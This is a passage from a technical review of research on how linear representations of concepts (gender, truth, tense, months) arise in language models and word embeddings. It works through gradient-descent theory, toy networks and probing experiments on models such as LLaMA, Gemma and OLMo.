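In the concept model of Jiang and colleagues, Theorem 3 leaves out the texts that settle gender. Theorem 4 covers two of them. The first settles that the next word is male and leaves everything else open, and the second does the same for female. Call their embeddings $f_1$ and $f_0$. For each pair of tokens that differ only in gender, let $v_c$ be the male unembedding minus the female one, where $c$ labels the pair. The loss is

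$$L = \sum_c \Big[\exp(-v_c\cdot f_1) + \exp(v_c\cdot f_0)\Big]$$

The first term falls as the male word becomes more likely relative to the female word after the male text, and the second falls as the female word becomes relatively more likely after the female text. Jiang and colleagues hold $f_1$ and $f_0$ fixed and let gradient descent adjust the differences $v_c$.

Each term in the loss involves at most one pair, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each pair. Each problem is to classify two examples by finding a vector that has a positive dot product with $f_1$ and a negative one with $f_0$. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such a loss makes the vector ever longer, while its direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest $v$ with $v\cdot f_1\ge 1$ and $v\cdot f_0\le -1$. Since every pair has the same two examples,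 every $v_c$ approaches the same direction, and the cosine similarity between any two of them tends to 1.

Suppose $f_1=(1,1)$ and $f_0=(-1,1)$. The max-margin solution is then $(1,0)$. Let the king–queen difference start at $(0,1)$ and the man–woman difference at $(0,-3)$, so that they point in opposite directions. If gradient descent takes very small steps, then when both first coordinates reach 2, the vectors are about $(2,\,0.16)$ and $(2,\,-1.11)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.83. When both first coordinates reach 5, the similarity is above 0.999.

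The data do not require this outcome. A difference that grew along $(1,0.5)$ would also drive the loss to zero, but the log-odds after the two texts would be in the ratio 1.5 to $-0.5$ instead of 1 to $-1$. If the king–queen difference grew along one of these directions and the man–woman difference along the other, the fit would be just as good in the limit, but the two pairs' log-odds would not be proportional. The data establish only that the wrong word is impossible. Gradient descent sets the ratio in which the log-odds grow, so its bias here affects the distribution itself.

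The published theorem requires only that $f_1$ and $f_0$ differ, which is not quite enough. If $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_0=(2,0)$, no vector has a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other. The first coordinate of every difference then converges to about $-0.23$ while the second stays at its initial value, so the differences do not align. The theorem holds if neither embedding is a positive multiple of the other.

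### How far this is from full training

A real training run also adjusts the embeddings, uses cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, and covers an enormous number of texts. Jiang and colleagues present their theorem as an analysis of one subproblem of this process. They argue that the subproblem matters because impossible words require the largest differences between unembeddings, so learning the zero probabilities should have the most influence on the directions.

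The restriction to two texts is the simplification that matters most. Both texts leave rank open, so each favours "king" over "queen" and "man" over "woman" together, or the reverse. Only for this reason do all pairs share the same problem. A text that settles both gender and rank, such as one about a king, separates "king" from "queen" but does not separate "man" from "woman", since neither can come next. With many such texts, each pair has its own set of examples and may have its own max-margin direction. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts. When a model learns only from texts about the first two, the differences for the second concept are parallel among tokens that share a value of the first, but not between tokens with different values. A wider range of texts removes this dependence. The alignment of royal and common pairs therefore still relies on the data, which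 must include texts that reveal gender without revealing rank.

### What stays where it started

Gradient descent treats the directions that predictions leave free in a simple way. In a softmax model, one step changes the unembedding of $y$ by

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(q(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x)\big)\,f(x)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $q$ is the distribution of the data and $p$ is that of the model. This is a weighted sum of embeddings. If the embeddings are fixed, the component of $g(y)$ that is orthogonal to all of them never changes. Whatever random values it had at the start, it keeps.

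In the setting of Theorem 4, differences with idle components become parallel only because their other components outgrow the idle ones, and this growth is slow. In the example above, the first coordinate after $t$ steps at a learning rate of 1 is roughly $\log 2t$. If two differences also have idle components of length 1 at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity reaches 0.99 after about 10,000 steps. With idle components of length 5, this would take about $10^{21}$ steps. The theorem's limit is the same in both cases, but in practice training could reach 0.99 only in the first.

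Idle components therefore stay small largely because the weights start small. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also helps, because idle components don't affect the predictions and so the prediction loss doesn't counteract their shrinkage. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps need not be weighted sums of embeddings and can change the idle components.

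Theorem 5 of Jiang and colleagues covers the case where the embeddings are also trained. A simpler example shows the mechanism. Let the loss be $\exp(-u\cdot v)$, with both vectors free to move. Each gradient step adds $\eta L v$ to $u$ and $\eta L u$ to $v$, where $L$ is the current loss. This multiplies $u+v$ by $1+\eta L$ and $u-v$ by $1-\eta L$. The sum grows without limit while the difference shrinks, so the two vectors converge on one direction. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the unembedding differences align with each other and with $f_1-f_0$. Their proof assumes that the two embeddings and all the unembedding differences start at right angles to one another and have equal lengths, which is approximately true of random vectors in high dimensions.

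Models that make the same predictions can differ in how closely their embedding and unembedding differences for a concept align. If both differences for gender are $(1,1)$, multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 lowers their cosine similarity from 1 to 0.20 without changing any prediction. Predictions alone would therefore not explain a similarity near 1 in a trained model.

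### Simulations and tests in LLaMA-2

To see whether the effect survives beyond the subproblem, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of concepts. They drew both the dependencies and the probabilities at random, with each concept's probability, given the concepts it depends on, between 0.3 and 0.7. The model stored one free vector for each context and each token, and learned to predict the full combination of concepts from a partly masked one. It had as many dimensions as there were concepts. The average cosine similarities between difference vectors for the same concept were as follows:

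| Simulation | Among unembeddings | Among embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, Adam | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, up to 50 masks | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

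The alignment is strong even though random dependencies generally violate Theorem 3's assumption of matching log-odds. Reducing the number of dimensions weakened the alignment only slightly. The near-perfect match between embeddings and unembeddings is the clearest evidence of implicit bias in these experiments, because equivalent models could lack this match.

However, the random graphs still keep some of the structure in the data. Given the concepts it depends on, a concept's log-odds stay between −0.85 and 0.85, while the log-odds that involve impossible tokens grow throughout training. Randomising the graph doesn't change the pattern of impossible tokens, which comes directly from the two-valued concepts. For example, a context that settles gender as male rules out every female token. A sharper control would place the same number of zero probabilities at random. If the differences still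 aligned, the data's concepts could not be the reason.

These runs also provide little evidence about idle directions, because a model with no more dimensions than concepts has few or none. Repeating the simulations with hundreds of spare dimensions and several starting scales would test whether the full vectors still align.

Jiang and colleagues compared embedding differences with unembedding differences in LLaMA-2. They averaged the embedding differences between sentences from translated books and their counterparts in another language. The French–Spanish difference was most similar to the unembedding directions from word pairs in those two languages and in related language pairs. They also used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "fast" and "slow". Cosine similarity averaged 0.042 for matching differences (maximum 0.161) and 0.011 for non-matching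 ones (maximum 0.081).

The higher similarity of matching pairs, which Jiang and colleagues read as support for Theorem 5, is weak evidence that gradient descent aligned the two sides of LLaMA-2. The dot product of an embedding difference and an unembedding difference is a change in log-odds, so the model's predictions determine its sign. If a pair of texts shifts the odds of "fast" against "slow" in the right direction, the difference between the texts' embeddings has a positive cosine similarity with the difference between the words' unembeddings in any model that makes the same predictions. Only the size of the similarity carries information about training, and it is 0.042, far below the 0.98 of the simulations.

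### Two concepts in a linear network

Theorems 4 and 5 predict perfect alignment in the limit of infinite training. In practice, alignment often rises and then falls, and levels off well below 1. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives how alignment changes throughout training for a simple network with two concepts, shape and colour. The inputs are red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. One matrix turns an input into a hidden vector, and a second turns the hidden vector into an output. Training minimises the squared error between the output and a target, plus a penalty on the size of the second matrix. The score $\alpha$ measures alignment as the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square among red items and the same step among blue items, computed from the average hidden vector of each class.

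Let $s$ be $+1$ for squares and $-1$ for circles, and $c$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. Any four class averages can take the form

$$z(s,c) = z_0 + s\,a + c\,b + sc\,e$$

The vector $a$ represents shape, $b$ represents colour, and $e$ is the interaction, which is the part of the effect of shape that depends on colour. The red step is $2(a+e)$ and the blue step is $2(a-e)$. If $a$ and $e$ are at right angles, the score is

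$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

So $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the concept. The steps are parallel if $\nu=0$, at right angles if $\nu=1$, and more than 90 degrees apart if $\nu>1$. The product $sc$ is the same kind of contrived concept as the previous section's grouping of male royals with female commoners. The inputs and targets have their own ratios, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$.

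Yang and colleagues make two main assumptions. The components are at right angles in the inputs, the targets and the initial hidden vectors, and the second matrix is always the best one for the current hidden vectors. Each component then grows independently. If $\lambda$ is its strength in the hidden layer, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ are its strengths in the inputs and targets,

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_x\lambda_y\,\lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

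where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty. Late in training, when $\gamma\lambda$ is large, the right side is close to $2\lambda_x\lambda_y/(\gamma\lambda)$. The square of $\lambda$ then grows in proportion to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$, so $\lambda$ itself is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y}$. The ratio of interaction to concept tends to $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, and the score ends at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

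Suppose the four inputs are perpendicular vectors of equal length, so $\nu_x=1$. With $\nu_y=0.04$, the targets score 0.92 and the hidden layer scores 0.67 after training. With $\nu_y=0.64$, these scores fall to 0.22 and 0.11.

By that stage, the outputs match the targets whatever the score is. If the targets contain some interaction, the first matrix could stretch or shrink it in the hidden layer while the second matrix compensates, giving any score strictly between $-1$ and 1. The final score therefore depends on which of these equivalent models training reaches, and the geometry of the inputs influences which one that is.

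If the targets contain no interaction, the interaction component in the hidden layer has zero growth rate and keeps its initial strength. The score still tends to 1, because the concept component grows forever. Longer hidden vectors allow a smaller second matrix, which reduces the penalty. As in Theorem 4, the interaction component becomes small relative to the concept component, but training doesn't remove it.

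### Overshoot and the order of limits

Early in training, when $\gamma\lambda$ is small, each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_x\lambda_y$. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1, the concept grows faster than the interaction and the score rises towards 1. The concept's growth then slows, the interaction catches up, and the score falls to its final value. Smaller initial weights make the exponential phase longer and the score's peak higher.

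In an example with $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=0.64$, the concept and the interaction start with equal strength, so the score starts at 0. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.01 for both, Yang and colleagues' solution gives a peak score of about 0.48. If it is one millionth, the peak is about 0.97. In both cases the score ends at 0.11.

During the overshoot, the network computes a different function from the one it ends with. Its output contains a fraction $\gamma\lambda/(1+\gamma\lambda)$ of each component of the target. In the run that starts at one millionth, the output contains only 3 percent of the interaction when it contains half of the concept component. The score is then 0.94. The steps are nearly parallel because the network has not yet learned that the effect of shape depends on colour. If training stopped then, the representation of shape would be nearly linear because the network had not finished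 learning the data.

The limiting score therefore depends on the order in which the two limits are taken. For any fixed starting weights, however small, the score tends to 0.11 as training time grows. If the starting weights shrink to zero first and training time grows afterwards, the score tends to 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that near-perfect alignment can look permanent in any run of realistic length. Early in the period of near-perfect alignment, however, the hidden vectors are still tiny and the network has hardly learned anything, so this part is of little use. The useful part begins once the network has learned the concept and ends when it learns the interaction. For very small starting weights, the equation implies that this part lasts about $1/(\nu_x\nu_y)-1$ times as long as learning the concept took. That factor is 24 when $\nu_x\nu_y=0.04$ and 0.56 when $\nu_x\nu_y=0.64$.

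### Depth, ReLU and next-token targets

With $L$ hidden layers, and under a further assumption that the layers grow in step, the last hidden layer ends with the ratio

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$$

A deeper network gives more weight to the targets. For $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=0.04$, the end score rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.84 with three and 0.90 with nine, but never exceeds the targets' score of 0.92. Within one network, later layers score higher than earlier ones when the targets score higher than the inputs. If the inputs score higher, depth has the opposite effect.

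Most networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. With ReLU, the inputs matter more and the targets less. When the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with a score of 1, but under some symmetry conditions a ReLU network does so only if $\nu_x\le 1$. Their formula gives a score of 0 at $\nu_x\approx 3.5$ and $-\tfrac13$ at $\nu_x\approx 6.5$, approaching $-1$ as $\nu_x$ grows. These scores are for the hidden vectors before ReLU is applied. Applying ReLU multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can only weaken a positive alignment.

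For language models, the important quantity is $\nu_y$. Yang and colleagues remark that it may not be negligible in next-token prediction, because each target is a single token drawn from a distribution. This sampling noise largely averages out over many examples, but the averages can also contain a strong interaction. If texts about male royals always continue with "king", those about female royals with "queen", those about other men with "man", and those about other women with "woman", each class has its own token and $\nu_y=1$. If $\nu_x=1$ too, the formula gives an end score of 0, so the embeddings have no common gender direction. If the next word is instead "he" or "she" half of the time, depending only on gender, then $\nu_y=\tfrac13$ and the score is 0.27. At 90 percent of the time, the score is 0.85. The formula assumes squared error, not cross-entropy, but it identifies a feature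 of text that would favour linear structure, which is that texts about kings and texts about other men share most of their continuations.

Yang and colleagues checked several of these trends in small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes. Across 20 random starts, larger initial weights lowered the peak score, deeper networks ended with higher scores, and later layers scored higher than earlier ones. They also disabled one nonlinear function just before the final vectors in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, which raised the alignment of all 18 bilingual concepts they tested. Linear probes did at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This experiment supports the claim that nonlinear functions weaken alignment, but it is not evidence about how the alignment arose in training.

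### Learning one direction at a time

Exponential growth at different rates also occurs when programs learn word vectors. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, derived the eigenvector result that the previous section used. They replace word2vec's loss with a polynomial approximation and use one vector per word. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, the loss becomes

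$$\frac{g}{4}\,\big\lVert WW^\top - M\big\rVert_F^2 + \text{constant}$$

where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors, $M$ is the table of co-occurrence statistics and $g$ is a positive constant. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Since the counts generally fix the lengths and angles of word vectors, training has no choice here of the kind that it has in a softmax model. It still has a choice about how much of the table to learn. From small starting weights, the strength of the vectors along the $k$th eigenvector follows an S-shaped curve, from its initial value $s_k^2$ up to the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The rise takes a time of about

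$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\log\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}$$

With $s_k^2 = 10^{-6}$, an eigenvalue of 10 gives a time of 1.6, and an eigenvalue of 1 gives 13.8. If training stops at time 5, the vectors contain the first pattern and almost nothing of the second. The word vectors gain dimensions one at a time until all the available dimensions are in use. When Karkada and colleagues trained this model and word2vec on Wikipedia, the two matched closely, and each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognisable topic.

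Stopping training early therefore changes which statistics the model reproduces, and so which differences are parallel. Directions that training has not reached stay near their initial size, so small starting weights again keep unused directions small.

The order in which a model learns patterns depends on its architecture and loss as well as on the data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that a linear network with a hidden layer learns strong patterns first, in rapid stages, while a network without one learns essentially all of them at the same time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified next-token model with squared error and finds that reweighting the error makes the model learn all the patterns simultaneously. Two models trained on the same text for the same time could therefore differ in the linear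 structure they have learned so far.

### Truth as a direction

Truth is a harder case than gender because no pair of words marks it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that truth becomes a direction because true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that can tell whether one statement is true can then better predict the next.

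The evidence from text comes from a corpus of 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1 percent of the sampled events are labelled as certainly false. The probability that two events from the same article were both labelled this way was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. But the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened. "The talks did not take place" is a true sentence about such an event, so the figures are only indirect evidence about false statements.

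For their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used artificial examples of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that has memorised the facts and also tracks truth reduces its loss on the last token by

$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

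This is 0.69 when $\rho=0.5$ and 0.056 when $\rho=0.99$.

Inferring truth thus helps the model predict the data, but nothing in the data favors encoding it linearly. Suppose that each attribute is correct for exactly one subject. After a true first statement, the model gives the correct second attribute a score of 10 and every other attribute 0. After a false one, it gives all attributes the same score. The log-odds between any two attributes then average to zero over all the second subjects after a true statement, and are always zero after a false one. The false cases therefore lie at the average of the true ones, so no linear function of these log-odds can separate the two groups.

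In the simplified network that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, the linear separation of true from false statements comes from normalisation, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed length. When the network processes an attribute, its attention layer adds the subject to which the attribute belongs and the attribute the network predicted, and subtracts the subject and attribute in the statement. These terms at least partly cancel if the statement is true, but if it is false they make the vector longer, in a direction that depends on the words. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separator exists before normalisation.

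Every vector also has a coordinate that marks the token's position, with a value of 1 before normalisation. Suppose that the four terms cancel exactly for true statements and have length 1 each for false ones. A true statement's vector then has length $\sqrt2$ and a false one's has length $\sqrt6$. Dividing by the length gives a position coordinate of 0.71 for true statements and 0.41 for false ones, so a threshold on this coordinate separates all the true statements from the false ones. Normalisation also makes the scores larger after true statements, which sharpens the prediction of the second attribute and lowers the loss.

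In this network, the output layer ignores the position coordinate, so truth can be read from a direction that the predictions do not constrain. The all-or-none theorem does not cover this direction, and another model could make the same predictions without having it. The architecture supplies the direction, though neither the data nor the predictions require it.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer network, with 512 subjects and $\rho=0.99$. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, around when the network began to lower its confidence after false statements. As in the analysis, the separation appeared only after normalisation. Raising $\rho$ to 0.999 delayed the separation. At $\rho=1$, when the data contain no false statements, it never appeared in the fully trained network, though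 it did in the simplified network with fixed attention. When the attention weights can change, a network trained only on true examples learns to ignore the first statement. Small transformers trained on paired English sentences, one type of fact at a time, also memorised the facts first and encoded truth later.

Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that real language models use exactly this mechanism. They did find that in Llama-3-8B, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also happen in a model that encoded truth nonlinearly. To test the truth direction itself, they added the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements to the model's 11th layer. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences, so the direction at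 that layer does affect the model's output.

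## Where do real language models show linear structure, and where do they not?

An explanation of linear structure should predict where that structure appears and where it is missing, and trained models provide many examples of both. Every example is evidence about at least one of three questions: whether the data contain the right regularity, whether the model fits the data closely enough to reproduce it, and which of the possible sets of vectors training selects.

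### Four questions put to two models

Valer and colleagues tested relational linearity, which holds when an affine function of a text's vector gives the model's answer to a question about that text. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 sentences. The questions were which of 20 languages a sentence is in, whether its tense is past, present or future, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true.

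They ran the model twice for each sentence, once on the sentence alone to get its vector and once with the question to get the probabilities of the permitted answers. They then trained a linear probe on the vectors to minimise the KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's.

Two checks guard against trivial success. For the random baseline, they shuffled the vectors among the sentences before training the same probe. They also computed a collapse score,

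$$\text{collapse} = 1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, scaled to equal 1 when all answers are equally likely. $\bar p$ is the model's average answer over the dataset, and $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of its individual answers. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the model gives them 90 and 10 percent for half of the sentences and the reverse for the other half, the score is 0.47. If it gives 90 and 10 percent every time, the score is 1, and a probe with all its weights at zero matches the model exactly.

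The collapse score also gives a tougher baseline, which Valer and colleagues don't use. A probe that ignores the sentence does best by always predicting $\bar p$. With $k$ possible answers, its average divergence is $(1-\text{collapse})\log k$. The "constant" column below lists this divergence, assuming natural logarithms. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well the probe's top answers match the model's.

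| Model and question | Collapse | KL, probe | KL, shuffled | KL, constant | F1, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Llama, subjectivity | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Llama, truth | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 2.19 | 6.16 | 2.34 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.70 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
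| Gemma, subjectivity | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, truth | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

In Llama, the probe removes most of the divergence for all four questions, but in Gemma it clearly does so only for tense. Gemma's answers about subjectivity barely vary, so the probe has almost nothing to predict and the result is uninformative. For language, Gemma's 2.19 is much better than the shuffled baseline but only slightly better than a constant prediction would be. The probe still identifies Gemma's top-ranked language far more often than the shuffled probe, whose F1 is 0.13, so the vectors contain some of the answer.

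For tense, the probe matches the top answers of both models equally well, but the divergence is much lower for Llama. Part of the gap arises because Gemma's answers are more extreme, so errors increase the divergence more. As a share of the constant prediction's divergence, the divergence is 4 percent for Llama and 22 percent for Gemma. The gap is compatible with the all-or-none theorem because the models have different distributions. The theorem also covers only the final layer, and the two divergences may not concern that layer. Valer and colleagues attribute them to the final layer in one place and to the middle layers in another.

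These results don't isolate one premise, because the two models differ in size, training text and tokenizer. On the subjectivity task, Llama's answers agree with the human labels slightly less well than always giving the most common label would, yet the probe recovers those answers with an F1 of 0.88. A model can therefore represent its answers almost linearly without having learned the distinction that the labels record.

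The result can also depend on how the answers are worded. When Valer and colleagues asked about truth with the answer pairs "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No", the divergence was 0.04 for all three in Llama but 0.42, 0.39 and 0.27 in Gemma. Each wording is a separate query under the definition, so a claim about how linearly Gemma represents truth has to specify the wording.

### How often a fact appears in training

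Hernandez and colleagues found that an affine map reproduced over 80 percent of the answers for countries and their largest cities, but less than 30 percent for stars and their constellations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the training text. They studied about two dozen factual relations in three models with public training data: OLMo with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion.

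They used the method of Hernandez and colleagues to estimate an affine map for each relation from eight examples. Their main measure, causality, is how often using the map to edit a subject's vector changes the model's answer as intended. For example, an edit to the vector for "Miles Davis" should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". For OLMo, they also counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, at eight points in training between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

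Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. It made little difference whether a relation reached its threshold early or late in training.

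This finding has more to do with how closely the model fits the data than with how regular the data are. Duplicating a corpus doubles every count but leaves all the log-odds unchanged, so if regularity alone were enough, a relation would not need a particular number of examples. A more natural explanation is that the model needs that many examples to learn the regularity, and that a larger model needs fewer. Merullo and colleagues describe Jiang and colleagues' matching log-odds condition as frequency-based, but it concerns ratios of probabilities, so a threshold in raw counts does not test it.

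A close fit isn't sufficient for linear structure, though. The larger OLMo named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when its prompt included five examples, but causality for that relation was only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model has evidently learned many of these facts without a single affine map that covers them, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it recalls them. Causality can also exceed accuracy during training. For the relation between foods and countries, causality reached 65 percent while accuracy was still 42 percent.

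Whether a study finds linear structure depends partly on its method. Valer and colleagues tested tense in Gemma with two methods. Their own probe matched the model's answers with an F1 of 0.95, while the method of Hernandez and colleagues reached only 0.48. The two methods used different prompts, so the comparison is not exact, but a relation that fails the test of Merullo and colleagues might still pass another.

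To check the link between frequency and linearity, Merullo and colleagues trained a regression that uses linearity scores to predict how often an object appears in the training text. When they fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65 percent of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 percent for a regression on the model's probabilities and accuracy. The predictions were still sometimes erratic. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

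Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish that frequency causes linearity, because they lacked the resources to retrain the models on altered text. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being about countries. Their conclusion that relations below the threshold "will not yield" such maps is too strong, since their abstract says that linear representations also form below it. An experimenter could train small models on texts that repeat the star facts thousands of times and leave the country facts rare. If the models then represented the star facts linearly but not the country facts, the case that frequency causes linearity would be much stronger.

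### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one direction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. In their example, latitude and longitude form a reducible feature because they can vary independently, whereas fixing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other.

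Engels and colleagues started with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the learned features that pointed in similar directions and scored each group for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. Each of the three was arranged in order around a circle.

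They then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, while Mistral answered 125 and 31. The researchers moved the part of the model's vector on the circle from one day's point to another's and replaced the rest with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with the other day's vector. Points between the days on the circle are also meaningful, since Mistral's vector for a day described as "very early" lies closer to the previous day, and the vector for "very late" lies closer to the next.

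Moving forward along these circles is a rotation, as it is on the ring of months in word vectors, so no single vector can be added to every month to reach the month three months later. But a matrix can represent a rotation, so relational linearity can hold even though parallelism fails.

The missing direction fits the account based on regularities in the data, since Karkada and colleagues derived such rings from how often months appear together. A theory based on these counts can therefore predict a straight direction for gender and none for "one month later". The success is only partial, because the theory concerns word vectors. Engels and colleagues found their circles in hidden layers, whose geometry the theory does not determine. They were also unsure why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. Few may exist, or their method may miss many.

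Critics of an early version of the work distinguished nonlinear features from multidimensional ones. Engels and colleagues agree with this distinction. They say their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of lying along a single direction.

### Codes that use magnitude instead of direction

A more serious exception comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, an older design that reads one token at a time and stores everything in a single vector. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. Networks of every size learned the task, with accuracy ranging from 95 percent for vectors of 48 numbers to 100 percent for the larger ones.

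Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To check, they searched for such subspaces, replaced the contents of some with those from another sequence, and looked at whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They did the same for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring symbols, and for a code in which each position has its own scale. The table shows how often each intervention worked:

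| Size of the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One scale per position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the smallest networks, the gates that let in new symbols close gradually over the sequence, so each symbol enters the vector at a different scale. This is called an onion representation, because reading an inner layer requires removing the outer ones first.

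A one-dimensional example shows why a linear probe can fail. Suppose that two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each $1$ or $-1$, and the network stores $h = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$. The four possible values of $h$ are $1.1$, $0.9$, $-0.9$ and $-1.1$. A threshold at zero recovers $x_1$, but $x_2$ alternates between $1$ and $-1$ across these values, so no single threshold recovers it. Recovering $x_2$ requires first working out $x_1$ and subtracting it from $h$.

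This result is relevant to whether training and architecture select for linear representations. Networks of every size were trained on the same task and data and fit them almost perfectly, but only the larger ones had a separate subspace for each position. Small size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Csordás and colleagues did find linear subspaces in networks of the smallest sizes when they trained them without feeding back their previous outputs as they repeated the sequence.

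The experiment refutes the claim that neural networks linearly represent everything they use, but it gives little evidence of how common nonlinear codes are in language models. The symbols were random, so they had none of the co-occurrence patterns that make gender or months easy to learn. The onion code also stores symbols that the network needs several steps later, whereas the identifiability theorems concern only the parts of a vector that affect the next token.

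*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) addresses both exceptions. It proposes a sparse autoencoder that finds one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next, much as one would read an onion code. On artificial data with a known hierarchy of concepts, this method recovered the structure better than standard autoencoders. It also found features in image models and image-text models that standard autoencoders missed, which the paper presents as evidence that not all useful features are linearly accessible. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with recurrent networks, because a linear probe trained on labelled examples might still find a feature that a standard autoencoder misses.

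### Directions that flip during a conversation

A linear representation can also look stable in short texts but fail in longer ones. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, researchers at Google DeepMind studied factuality in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its vector at the answer. They then used logistic regression to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. Finally, they put various conversations before the questions and scored the new vectors along the same direction.

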